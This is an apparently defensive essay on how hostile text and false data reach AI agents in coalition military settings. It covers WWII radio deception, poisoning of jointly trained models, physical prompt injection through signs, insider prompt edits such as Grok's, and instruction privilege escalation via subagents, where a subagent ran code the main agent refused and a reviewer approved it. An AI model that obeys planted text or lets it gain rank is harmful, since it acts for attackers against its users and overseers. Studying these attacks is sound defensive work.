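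The security check could work when the recipient acted on it. A month before Lauwers's capture, the Germans arrested Willem van der Reyden, an operator for MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and made him transmit. He left out his check, and MI6 broke off contact, according to TracesOfWar's *England game*. But an enemy who knows the check can include it. According to the German police officer Joseph Schreieder, Van der Reyden also gave the Germans another operator's code and security check. *North Pole Documents* (1964), a CIA research note on the original German papers, found support for Schreieder's version of the case.

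The Germans learned about arriving agents from London's messages on the SOE channels, and sent back reports of a resistance movement that didn't exist. In May 1943, an SOE memo listed 62 cells with about 420 men, "well equipped with stores" and ready for action. By October, SOE had sent 56 agents. The Germans had been waiting for 43 of them, and only eight of the 56 survived. The damage also spread to people who had never used the radios. The CIA note records that the operation led the Germans to a Dutch political committee and the spy and sabotage networks attached to it. London also used one of the channels to arrange the first contact for an agent it was sending to guide the underground press, and the contact was apparently working for the Germans.

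There was another sign besides the missing checks. Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, later claimed to have noticed that the Dutch messages contained none of the coding errors that agents in other countries made. Lashmar and Staerck report that people had raised serious doubts by July 1942, but that the head of the Dutch section ignored them. SOE's own review criticised the failure to test suspicions. Hugh van der Mandele, who has written on the affair, suggests that psychologists would call this tunnel vision, and notes that other SOE sections also missed signs that the enemy had turned their radios.

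A harness could apply the check more strictly than London did by holding back every message that lacked it before any model read the text. A language model deciding whether to trust such a message might accept an innocent explanation for the missing check, such as a tired operator, though nobody appears to have tested this. Strict enforcement would sometimes cut off an honest ally who had forgotten the check. A person would also have to supply the check, because a tablet or gateway that signs messages automatically will keep signing them after the enemy takes control. It can't deliberately omit the check, as Lauwers did when he left out his mistakes.

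### Captured tablets

In August 2023, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) announced that it had blocked an attempt to enter the system Ukrainian forces use to exchange combat data. It blamed Sandworm, a hacking group controlled by Russian military intelligence. According to the SBU, the Russians had captured Ukrainian tablets on the battlefield and planned to use the tablets' existing access to spread malware and get into the system. The Record's *Ukraine says it thwarted attempt to breach military tablets* cites a technical report in which the SBU described at least seven new malicious programs and said the hackers wanted to move from the tablets to other connected devices. The SBU said it had stopped them in the planning phase.

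Later that month, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published an analysis of the malware, NCSC's *Infamous Chisel* (2023). About once a day, the malware searched an infected device for files, including those from messaging apps and applications specific to the Ukrainian military, and sent them to the attackers. It looked for configuration files every ten minutes and scanned the local network roughly every two days. The agencies took the scanning as a clear sign that the attackers intended to interact with other devices nearby.

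This is good evidence that the attackers could read data, but weaker evidence that they could change it. The malware let them log in to the device through a hidden connection and included a tool for copying files. Part of it ran with root privileges, which give almost complete control of a device. The security company Lookout found that one component also changed the tablet's settings. So the attackers could probably alter what was on a tablet, but neither the NCSC analysis nor the SBU reported that they sent a false position or message into the Ukrainian system.

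It's also unclear how much the Russians read. The SBU said it had kept Russian intelligence from getting sensitive information, such as where Ukrainian forces were deployed. But the head of its cyber department, Illia Vitiuk, told NPR that the Russians might have learned something about individual Starlink terminals, perhaps "hundreds" of them (*Inside Russia's attempts to hack Ukrainian military operations*, 2023). One of the programs collected the terminals' settings, which could help locate the units using them. The SBU has an interest in reporting a success, and NPR mentions Ukrainian cybersecurity experts who thought the government hadn't been open enough about what earlier breaches had exposed.

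Vitiuk said that the systems are divided so that a captured tablet shows only what its user was allowed to see. This limits what an attacker can read, but may do less to limit false reports. If a soldier's tablet can add a sighting to a shared map, the sighting reaches everyone who can view that part of the map, including people whose information the soldier cannot open. Those viewers may include allies. Delta, one of the Ukrainian platforms that Russian hackers have repeatedly targeted, had recently passed a NATO review of whether it could work with Western systems, according to NPR.

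Suppose an enemy gained the same kind of control over the ally that supplies the fictional brigade's track feed, and could write to the feed. Spotlighting might help the agent ignore commands planted there, but the enemy could still mislead the agent by moving a tank symbol from the ford to the bridge. The random identifiers described earlier wouldn't expose the change either, because ordinary software would look up the sender and correctly name the ally.

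### What an independent sensor adds

Suppose the ally's feed delivers 10,000 messages, 200 of which are false. The ally's system signs them all, so checking the signatures removes none of the false ones. A valid signature shows which key signed a message and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the message is true.

The brigade also has a sensor of its own, such as a drone, which the enemy does not control. When the ally's message is true, the sensor confirms it 90% of the time. When it is false, the sensor wrongly confirms it 10% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a confirmed message is false:

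P(false | confirmed) = (0.02 × 0.1) / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.9) ≈ 0.2%.

For a message that the sensor doesn't confirm, the probability is

P(false | not confirmed) = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 16%.

The same result in numbers of messages is:

| Messages | True | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages with valid signatures | 9,800 | 200 | 2% |
| Those the sensor confirms | 8,820 | 20 | 0.2% |
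| Those the sensor does not confirm | 980 | 180 | 16% |

Confirmation by the sensor makes a message about nine times less likely to be false. The 1,160 unconfirmed messages include 180 of the 200 false ones, but an agent that discarded them all would lose more than five true messages for each false one it caught. How the agent should treat an unconfirmed message, which has about a 16% chance of being false, depends on how it plans to use the message.

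These percentages are invented. An average of 2% can hide a much worse problem because an enemy, unlike a faulty sensor that produces errors more or less anywhere, chooses which messages to falsify. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 messages concern the northern bridge and the enemy puts 100 of its 200 false ones among them. A quarter of the messages about the bridge are then false, although the rate for the whole feed remains 2%. A message about the bridge still has a 3.6% chance of being false if the sensor confirms it, and a 75% chance if it does not. A commander about to cross the bridge needs those figures, which the ally's long record of accurate reporting doesn't provide.

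### Two allies, one source

A second ally's report may not independently confirm a message, because the ally may be passing on data it received. Coalition partners exchange data because none of them can see the whole battlefield. Typically, a gateway translates one nation's data into a shared format, a partner adds the data to its own map, and that partner's gateway sends out the updated map.

Suppose the first ally's system reports tanks at the northern bridge, and a second ally relays the report. The brigade's agent now has two reports with different senders and different valid signatures. The second ally may have given the track a new number, rounded the position and recorded when its own system received the report. If either ally used a language model to summarise or translate, the wording will differ too. Every label is accurate, but both reports come from one sensor, or one enemy. Intelligence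 analysts call this circular reporting, particularly when a report returns to its originator looking like confirmation.

The calculation above shows that the second report adds little evidence. An ally that relays everything confirms true and false messages alike, so the chance that the message is false stays at 2%. If the second ally relays half the time and otherwise checks with a sensor as good as the brigade's, its confirmation lowers the chance to about 1.2%. To get the full benefit of the sensor, the agent would need to know whether the ally had checked the message or only relayed it.

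More copies make the agent's mistake worse. If the agent treated two relayed reports as if they came from two independent sensors of the same quality, it would put the chance of a false message at about 0.025%, when the chance was still 2%, about 80 times higher. An agent that settled disagreements by majority vote would have a similar problem, because an enemy in one ally's network could win the vote as soon as two other partners repeated that ally's report.

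The 18 radio channels in the Netherlands are an extreme example. They appeared to belong to separate operators, but the Germans controlled them all, so their agreement was no evidence that the resistance existed. London eventually heard the truth from two SOE agents who had escaped from a German camp in August 1943. Lashmar and Staerck recount that when the two men reached Britain, the authorities locked them up in Brixton Prison in case they were German double agents. This caution was reasonable, since the Germans might well have sent such men. But an AI agent that judged reports by counting sources would also have trusted the radios, which still numbered 11 that November, over the two escapees.

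To avoid counting copies, the harness must be able to trace each report to its original observation. Partners could attach an identifier to every observation and keep it through each translation and summary, so that ordinary software could group the reports. This depends on the partners' cooperation, and an ally may not want to reveal which of its sensors saw the tanks, although an identifier that means nothing to outsiders would reduce that concern. An enemy with write access could also give one invented sighting two identifiers. Two sensors with separate owners can still make the same mistake, for example if a dummy tank fools them both. The 10% in the calculation assumes that the brigade's sensor is no more likely to err when the ally is wrong.

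### Models that allies train together

Allies could also share an error through a jointly trained model of the kind that Lee and colleagues consider. The nations exchange updated weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and combine them into a new shared model. No nation has to hand over its documents, so the others can't inspect them for false entries.

A hostile participant might extract secrets, spread false information, benefit from the model while withholding its own data, or introduce subtle errors in how the model reasons about missions and equipment. Lee and colleagues present all four as forms of prompt injection, but they also distinguish prompt injection, which interferes with a model after deployment, from data poisoning, which tampers with its training data. Their misinformation attack changes training data and weights, so by their definition it is mostly poisoning.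 Spotlighting and instruction hierarchies would be of little use against it, because the falsehood is already in the model before the harness supplies any text.

Lee and colleagues call their work a perspective paper, and its threats and remedies are untested. They expect poisoned updates to spread errors widely. This is plausible, but combining the weights might also dilute one hostile nation's contribution, and only an experiment could show which effect is stronger. Experiments are also needed to show how well their proposed wargames would work, and how well further models would watch for anomalies and refer serious ones to people. Lee and colleagues give no detection rate, false alarm rate or cost for any of these proposals.

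A basic experiment would train the shared model twice, once with only honest participants and once with one participant planting a specific falsehood, such as a wrong load limit for a type of bridge. The researchers could then count how often each version repeats the falsehood. They should also question separate agents built on the poisoned model, because two allied headquarters using it might give the same wrong answer without exchanging any messages about the bridge.

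## Who is the author when sensor output becomes text?

An enemy who can't get into an ally's network can still put words in front of a friendly camera, or speak on a radio frequency that the brigade monitors. This requires no stolen key and no fault in the camera, the receiver or their software. Because the agent works with text, a program has to convert the image or sound first, and the harness usually records the sensor and that program as the source, even though the words may be the enemy's.

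### Four conversions

To read a sign in a drone photograph, an optical character recognition (OCR) program finds the areas that look like writing and works out the characters. Whoever painted the sign controls its wording, size and position, but not when the drone passes. The enemy controls the whole page of a captured document and may have left it to be found. The harness would typically label the resulting text with the drone or scanner, the time and the OCR program, and this label can be accurate without identifying the writer.

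Intercepted speech goes through more steps. Suppose the enemy colonel gives his order over the radio, and the brigade's software processes it as follows:

| Step | Result | Source on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The colonel's voice | Frequency and time |
| Transcription | His words in his own language, with some errors | Speech recognition program |
| Translation | "Leave the northern bridge and dig in at the ford." | Translation program |
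| Summary | "The battalion should leave the northern bridge and dig in at the ford." | The brigade's intelligence section |

The colonel controls what he says, and if he suspects the brigade is listening, he can choose his words with its agent in mind. The speech recogniser then selects among words that sound alike, and the translator selects an English phrasing. By the last row, although nobody has tampered with anything, a quoted command has become a recommendation from a friendly source, and a reader can't tell whose battalion should move.

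The brigade's drone captions come from a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images. The developer writes the model's standing instructions, such as to describe vehicles and obstacles, and the enemy controls part of the scene. If a roadside sign reads "Road closed", the model might write that a sign says so, or it might write that the road is closed. The second caption leaves out that the only evidence was a sign. In both cases, the label would name the drone and the captioning model.

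Ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which the brigade might monitor if its supplies arrive by sea. The position normally comes from a satellite navigation receiver, but the crew types in the destination. AIS also carries some provenance information. *A Large-Scale AIS Dataset from Finnish Water* (2026) explains that special codes show when a position was entered by hand, when the equipment estimated it from earlier movement, or when the positioning system isn't working. But the ship's own transponder sends these codes, so a forger can set them too.

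Software can decode AIS without a language model and keep the crew's words in their own field. If the harness labels the whole message "AIS", it attributes the crew's claim and the receiver's measurement to the same source. A language model may then combine them. In *Using LLMs for Analyzing AIS Data*, Merten, Dejaegere and Sakr (2025) tried several ways for models to answer questions about ship movements, including from the raw data. *Context-Enriched Natural Language Descriptions of Vessel Trajectories* (2026) used models to write accounts of passenger ships' voyages from more than 212,000 recorded positions.

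The model in *AIS-LLM* (2025) explains what ships are doing. In one example, it described a 45-degree turn to port as a normal manoeuvre towards the ship's destination. The turn was measured, but the model judged it to be normal. If the crew entered the destination, the description also repeats their unverified claim as though the model had established it.

### Why marking comes too late

Datamarking inserts markers into text, so it can't be applied to a photographed wall or a recorded voice until a model converts it to text. If the enemy has put a sign on the wall, the captioning model therefore reads it without markers. The harness can mark the caption afterwards, but the sign may already have changed what the caption contains. If the sign led the model to leave out four tanks, marking the caption would not restore them.

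Marking the caption may still stop the planning agent from obeying a command that the captioning model copied from the sign, but it can't show the agent which words came from the sign. Separating the outsider's words is easier with OCR and AIS, because the software can keep them verbatim in their own field and the harness can mark only that field. Even then, a long enough text could imitate a separate report, as in the data injection attacks that Choi and colleagues studied.

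In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to the lack of explicit provenance for text in a scene. A model receives a safety notice, an advertisement and an attack in the same way, as pixels. They tested seven models on image editing and robot action planning, adding both helpful and misleading text to the images. They counted a misleading text as successful if it moved the model's plan closer to the attacker's goal than to the user's.

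One comparison by Chang and colleagues comes close to measuring the effect of conversion. They added a step in which the model extracted any text or symbols from the image before planning. Misleading text then became more effective against six of the seven models. Its success rate rose from 5.5% to 36.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 11.5% to 29.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but fell from 8.0% to 2.4% with GPT-4o. Chang and colleagues describe this step as moderately suppressing attacks, but only the GPT-4o result fits that description. They acknowledge that when the model transcribes a sign falsely claiming that the user's task is finished, the transcribed text can act as a second injection.

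For the brigade, this suggests that sending an agent the transcript of a sign could be riskier than showing it the picture, though this is an inference from photographs and household scenes. The same may happen with speech, but Chang and colleagues tested only images.

### Signs that redirect robots and drones

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether printed or displayed signs could take over vehicles that use a vision-language model to make decisions. The US Air Force's research office partly funded the work, although the tasks were civilian. The attacker knew the target model's task and could query the model in advance. A program then searched for wording and colours that worked from many viewpoints.

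In one task, a drone had to choose a rooftop for an emergency landing. A sign on the unsafe roof misled GPT-4o in 72.8% of trials with the images used to prepare the attack and 71.4% with new ones. In a simulated flight, the drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but went to the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign.

Burbano and colleagues also printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robotic vehicle that had an obstacle in its path. GPT-4o chose to drive on in 87.8% of cases when the sign was on the obstacle and 92.5% when it was beside the route, compared with 4.3% without a sign. InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, did so in 54.3% and 42.1% of cases, compared with 17.4% without a sign. One of GPT-4o's explanations included the risk of a crash but cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to continue.

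*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks by someone who didn't know what the user had asked the model to do. On a real ground vehicle, attacks using signs still succeeded between 80% and 98% of the time against six models. However, an attack counted as successful if the model's reply contained a particular word, even if the vehicle would have handled the rest of the task correctly.

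The attacks succeeded much less often when the text was farther away or smaller in the image. With GPT-4o, the success rate fell from 93% when the sign was one metre from the vehicle to 36% at five metres. In a simulated city, it fell from 92% to 8% as the object carrying the text shrank from 13% of the image to 3%. An enemy trying to influence a drone high above the battlefield would therefore need very large lettering, unless the drone zoomed in. A ground robot, or software reading a captured document, would be a much easier target.

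In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) examined which signs a model obeys. They photographed a table with plastic fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and asked models to plan how a robot arm should sort the fruit and vegetables. They combined 20 hostile notes with three table layouts and three versions of the user's command, and added a harmless note for comparison. There were 5,670 trials in total. The arm didn't carry out the plans.

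Notes that looked like labels for a basket or work area never succeeded. Notes presented as coming from the system, the operator or a safety authority succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on the user's command. In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. The model had treated the note as a reason to act, although a piece of paper on a table has no authority over the robot.

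The attacks succeeded more often when the user's command was more detailed. Their overall success rate against Gemini was 21.3% when the user just asked for a fruit to go in the blue basket, and 41.2% when the user spelled out the sorting rule. Samarakoon and colleagues think an explicit rule gives an attacker something to rewrite with a hostile note. If this holds for military tasks, a carefully worded order won't necessarily protect a robot from hostile text on a sign.

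They also tested three defences, with these attack success rates:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second call to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering all detected text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen's low rate seems partly due to overlooking the notes. In about 80% of the failed attacks on it, its explanation didn't mention the note, so Samarakoon and colleagues warn that a more conspicuous note might succeed. Even with the instruction to ignore text, GPT-4o still followed two of the notes every time when the command included the sorting rule.

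Covering the text worked perfectly here, but the notes were large, clear and always in the same place. Covering text also would not stop an attack that uses no visible words. Chang and colleagues made small changes to pixels using full access to the weights of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the model's plan followed the attacker's misleading goals in 94.2% of cases. Compressing the image as a JPEG cut this to 3.6%, and the altered images hardly affected GPT-4o. Such changes are hard to make to a real landscape but would be easier to make to a picture file on a captured phone, particularly if the brigade used an open model that the enemy could also download.

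The models in these four studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the attackers didn't adapt their signs to the defences. Newer models resist hostile text much better than older ones, so they may also resist signs better. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a paper on wearable cameras, describes research on text in physical scenes as still limited.

### What if sensors reported only numbers and categories?

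A developer could have the drone's software produce a fixed record instead of a caption. The record might contain a vehicle type from a list, a count, a position and a heading. Ordinary software would reject anything else, so a sentence painted on a wall could not reach the planning agent.

An outsider can write far more in some fields than in others. The AIS destination field holds 20 characters from a set of 64, which allows 64^20, or about 10^36, different entries. A field limited to 16 types of ship allows only 16 entries, so a developer can read them all in advance to make sure that none is an instruction.

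However, the model that fills in the record still receives the enemy's sign as input. In the sorting experiment, the robot's target could only be the red, green or blue basket, and the notes succeeded by changing the target's colour. The landing drone had only two roofs to choose from. When the permitted values are actions, a sign can still determine which one the model selects. A sensor should therefore report what it observes and leave the choice of action to another part of the system.

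An observation can still be false. Burbano and colleagues tested a drone program that searched for a police car by asking a model whether each vehicle matched the description. When they added suitable lettering to images of other cars, GPT-4o wrongly identified them as police cars in 92% of trials. A fixed format would not have stopped this attack, because it only changed the answer from "no" to "yes". Armies have long used false markings to fool people, and if an enemy painted friendly markings on its trucks, the brigade's drone might also report them as friendly.

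Numeric data, such as AIS ship positions, is no safer by itself. In June 2021, AIS tracks showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen leaving Odesa and sailing to within about two nautical miles of the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. USNI News reported at the time that webcams showed both ships still at their berths in Odesa. Someone had falsified the tracks, and the public evidence doesn't establish who. An agent that accepted only numbers would have placed both warships near the base and needed another source, such as the webcams, to discover the mistake.

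Fixed formats also lose information. An intercept reduced to a frequency, a time and a length would omit the colonel's order, which is the reason for listening to him. A more detailed record could include the unit, the type of order and the destination, but it might still have no field for a remark that the bridge has a cracked support, because the developer hadn't expected such a remark. Captured documents pose the same problem, since they are often valuable for something nobody knew to look for.

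A drone may need to read text in a scene, such as a sign marking a minefield, because ignoring it could be fatal. When Chang and colleagues had a filter remove all embedded text before GPT-4o edited an image, the success rate of ordinary misleading text fell from 7.8% to zero, but the share of helpful notices that the model followed also fell, from 55.9% to zero. Ling and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Covering all text gave the strongest protection but removed useful signs, while covering only suspicious keywords preserved more of the signs but let more attacks through.

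Burbano and colleagues doubt that authentication can determine which instructions a machine should follow in public places. A household robot might accept orders only from the family, but a self-driving car has to respond to a stranger directing traffic around an accident. They argue that the car must judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its surroundings and mission.

Chang and colleagues built a system that attempts this. One model call extracts the text in a scene, another judges whether it is helpful or misleading, and a third makes the plan. When GPT-4o edited the images, misleading text succeeded at most 5.3% of the time across seven kinds of attack, and the model followed at least 80.7% of helpful notices. The added steps raised the share of helpful notices that GPT-5 followed from 3.7% to 97.0%.

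These results are much better than the filter's, but a wrong judgment would have serious consequences. When the system classifies a sign as helpful, it sets aside the user's instruction and plans only from the sign. An enemy sign that passed as a safety notice would replace the officer's request. Chang and colleagues also tailored the rules for judging signs to each setting, so a headquarters would have to write and test its own.

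The brigade could instead use different formats for different sensors. Fixed records suit routine vehicle counts and ship positions because the planning agent rarely needs anyone's words for these. For intercepts and captured documents, the harness could give the agent a short record of who seems to have ordered what, and keep the recording or image for an analyst. The harness should also preserve the words "the enemy colonel ordered" through every translation and summary. The agent would then be less likely to mistake the colonel's order for one addressed to it, though it could still receive a false account of his plans.

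## How does hostile text get into channels the agent obeys?

The brigade's agent has a duty to obey its system prompt and the brigade's standing procedures, so hostile text is more dangerous there than in data the agent has no duty to obey, such as a drone photograph of an enemy sign. An insider with permission to edit the prompt or procedures can add hostile text to them. The harness can also unintentionally move an outsider's text into a higher-ranked role.

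### Where an agent gets its instructions

The table lists the main texts from which the brigade's agent takes instructions. Editing rights differ between organisations, so the second column describes a typical arrangement. The ranks are based on *When Context Gets Root*, which traced how six harnesses for coding agents load their files.

| Text | Who can usually edit it | Rank the harness gives it |
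|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The contractor's developers and administrators | System |
| Standing procedures | The staff officers responsible for them, and whoever runs the file server | System or user if the harness loads them automatically, tool if the agent looks them up |
| Shared library | Several staff sections, sometimes allied ones | Tool |
| Skill files (packaged instructions for one kind of task) | Administrators, or any user who may install them | System for the short description, user for the instructions |
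| Stored memory | The agent, which saves notes as it works | Varies between products |

A text's rank depends on how the software loads it. Programmers often put standing instructions for an agent in a file called AGENTS.md. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, gives that file the rank of a user message, while the harnesses Kimi and OpenCode rank it above user messages. If the harness doesn't load the file and the agent finds it in a search, it has only the rank of a tool result. A headquarters that switched products could therefore change the rank of its standing procedures without editing them.

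People who have no permission to edit an agent's stored memory can still influence what it contains. Suppose a report describes the ford road as the brigade's usual supply route, and the agent saves this as a note. A week later the note may enter the context as something the agent already knows, with no sign of who wrote the report.

An instruction hierarchy can't protect the brigade from someone who edits the system prompt, and may even help that person. Suppose an administrator working for the enemy adds a line telling the agent to prefer the ford whenever two routes take about the same time. The line has a genuine system label, so under the hierarchy the model should follow it, even over an officer's lower-ranking instruction to treat both routes equally. Better training in the hierarchy would make the agent obey the administrator more reliably. Spotlighting wouldn't help either, because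 the harness marks only text classified as untrusted.

### The change to Grok's prompt

In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI said that someone changed the prompt for its chatbot Grok on the social network X without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about something else.

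xAI already had a review process for prompt changes. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company said that someone had circumvented it, and promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. Engadget notes that xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. The explanation comes from the company, which had an interest in presenting the change as one person's misconduct.

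The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised modification for an incident in February, about three months earlier. xAI has since posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, where outsiders can check them for suspicious lines. A headquarters couldn't publish its agent's prompt without helping an enemy write messages for the agent, but it could let more of its own staff read the prompt.

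People noticed the change to Grok quickly because it affected public answers on unrelated subjects. An insider at the brigade could make a less noticeable change, such as having the agent favor the ford only when it compares two similar routes, and the rest of the agent's work would look normal.

### The US Army's memo

Reports from 2025 raised doubts about how well the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) system controlled its own users. NGC2 replaces separate Army systems for functions such as artillery, logistics and airspace management with shared data and applications. On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the Army's chief information office, signed an internal memo that said the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk". Breaking Defense first reported the memo, and Reuters later saw it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and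 Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025).

The memo said that any authorised user could reach all applications and data, whatever their clearance or need, and that no log tracked what users did. The platform also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army hadn't assessed for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that needed assessment. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) quotes Chiulli's conclusion that these problems left the system vulnerable to insiders as well as outside attackers.

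The Army didn't dispute that the memo existed. Its chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the review had helped the programme office and the vendor sort through the vulnerabilities quickly and mitigate them. Anduril, which leads the project, called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said the concerns had already been addressed. Palantir, one of its partners, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. The replies quoted in these reports don't specify how the Army restricted access or when it began logging.

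The memo describes users who could see and misuse data they didn't need, but the reported passages don't establish that those users could edit an agent's prompt or procedures. No public account describes anyone doing so. The missing log still matters because, if someone had changed a shared text, the Army might have been unable to find out who.

NGC2 has changed a great deal since then. In July 2026, the Army announced that NGC2's prototype phase had ended and the Army was ready to supply it across the force, according to DVIDS's *Army leaders* (2026). An Army official said in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators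 checked whether an attacker had compromised it.

More organisations are also contributing to the system. Axios counted more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. In October 2026 the Army awarded nine companies $93.6 million to build applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). Scanning the applications' code can reveal software flaws, but it probably wouldn't reveal a false sentence about the ford in a document that an application supplies to an agent.

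### Approval, logs and separated duties

The brigade could protect the agent's instructions with the controls organisations already use for changes to important software and records. One is two-person approval, where an edit takes effect only after a second person accepts it. This stops an insider who acts alone, unless they can bypass the process, as someone reportedly did at xAI, or use a colleague's account.

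The second person also has to recognise a hostile edit. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers some discouraging evidence from software development. It studies README files, which explain how to install and use a program. Agents often read these files in order to carry out the steps. The attacker in the study could only publish or modify such files. In one scenario, a contributor adds hostile instructions to a popular project's documentation, where reviewers may overlook them.

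Kao and colleagues built a benchmark from 500 real README files by planting instructions meant to make an agent send out private files. Some were worded as direct commands and others as helpful suggestions, requests from the team or company policy. The attacks succeeded up to 85% of the time against a commercial agent that operates a computer, with similar results in five programming languages and at three positions in the file. None of the 15 people in a separate user study detected the planted instructions. Twelve rule-based defences and six based on language models also failed to detect them reliably without too many false alarms.

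With only 15 participants, the true detection rate could plausibly be as high as 18%. If two reviewers each had an 18% chance of noticing a hostile instruction, independently of each other, they would catch it

1 − 0.82² ≈ 33%

of the time. The brigade's reviewers might do much better, since they would know the subject and could compare the old wording with the new. But an experienced officer could still accept a plausible preference for the ford, particularly if a trusted colleague proposed it.

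Reviewers may also approve a document without reading everything it links to. The agents that Kao and colleagues tested followed links in README files and carried out instructions from the linked pages. If the brigade's procedure for river crossings links to an engineering guide elsewhere on the network, an insider can change the guide after two officers have approved the procedure. The harness would need to apply the same approval rule to the guide, or prevent the agent from taking instructions from it.

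A change log records who changed what and when. It won't stop a hostile edit, but it can help staff find the edit and restore the earlier text. This works only if someone reads the log and the people whose changes it records can't alter it. If an insider uses a colleague's stolen credentials, the log will show the colleague's name. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes an insider who uses compromised credentials to download models and system prompts. The paper recommends watching for unusually large downloads, sudden rises in outgoing traffic, and models that move from testing into service without authorisation.

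The Army has tools that record what administrators change and give them extra privileges only for set periods. It was using these tools on part of its systems in September 2025 and expected to use them more widely by the end of that year, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Extending ICAM into field units as the Army readies automated account provisioning* (2025). The brigade could use the same approach to let an administrator change the agent's prompt only during scheduled maintenance. An edit outside those hours would then fail or set off an alarm.

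Software can also check that nobody has modified an approved prompt, one of the protections described in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026). The check would detect an edit made outside the approval process, but not a hostile edit that the reviewers had approved.

Separating duties means that different people write a procedure, approve it and install it for the agent. An insider then needs their help, or access to their accounts, to plant hostile text. Large organisations can find this separation difficult even in ordinary administration. The US defence department's chief information officer listed access control and the segregation of duties among long-standing weaknesses in systems that affect the department's financial audits. At night, a brigade may have only one person who knows how to update the agent. If the rules let that person act alone in an emergency, an insider in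 the job could falsely claim there was one.

### How software promotes a stranger's text

These controls apply to people who edit trusted texts, but they don't cover a harness that takes a sentence from an ordinary file and later presents it as a user's request. *When Context Gets Root*, published in August 2026, calls this instruction privilege escalation. The harness attaches a real user or system label to the attacker's text, so the attacker needs no account on the system and doesn't have to fool the model about the label.

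Hostile text can gain authority when an agent gives part of its work to a subagent, another model working in a fresh context. The harness passes the task to the subagent as a user message. If the main agent took the task from a hostile file, the file's instruction now has user rank instead of tool rank, and nothing in the subagent's context shows where it came from.

Text from a hostile file can also reach an agent as a user message if it gets into a saved goal or a scheduled task. Some harnesses let an agent save a goal, then repeat it in new user messages until the agent finishes or abandons the work. An agent can also schedule a task, and the harness later sends the saved text back to it as a user message. Scheduling makes the attack harder to trace because hours or days may separate the hostile file from the action.

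The paper defines the escalation with three ranks:

tool < user < system.

Let *P*(*c*) be the rank at which a text *c* first reaches the agent, and *P_k*(*c*) the rank the harness gives it after rebuilding the context *k* times. Escalation has occurred if

*P_k*(*c*) > *P*(*c*).

The definition includes cases where no harm results, such as a legitimate subagent task copied from a file, so the problem can go unnoticed in normal use.

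In one experiment, researchers gave Codex, running on GPT-5.5, a project containing a program whose code would plainly let an outsider run commands on the user's computer. When the main agent read a request to start the program, it inspected the code and refused. When it instead passed the request to a subagent, the subagent started the program. Both agents used the same model, but the subagent had received the request as a user message.

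The researchers then switched on automatic review, in which another model judges each proposed action from a record of the conversation. The reviewer correctly rated the action as high risk but still approved it, because it mistook the relabelled text for the user's explicit permission.

### How often it worked

The full test covered six harnesses and 13 objectives, including stealing credentials, deleting a database, switching off a security monitor and taking remote control of the computer. The attacker controlled only files that the agent would read while setting up a simple to-do application. For comparison, the researchers tried three known attacks that left the hostile text at the tool rank. Each attack had up to ten attempts per objective.

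| Harness | Objectives reached by the best known attack | Escalation attack, success per attempt | Success once the text had risen in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0 of 13 | 31.7% | 100.0% |
| Codex | 0 of 13 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 7 of 13 | 61.7% | 96.2% |
| Qwen Code | 1 of 13 | 61.7% | 100.0% |
| Kimi | 0 of 13 | 64.9% | 96.2% |
| OpenCode | 1 of 13 | 72.5% | 96.2% |
| Claude Code, with review | 0 of 13 | 37.1% | 86.7% |
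| Codex, with review | 0 of 13 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen Code, with review | 0 of 13 | 59.1% | 100.0% |

The escalation attack eventually reached all 13 objectives in every row. The paper's headline mean success rate of 97.3% is the average of the last column, which leaves out attempts in which the main agent never passed on the hostile text. The per-attempt success rates average about 65%, which better reflects how often the whole attack worked.

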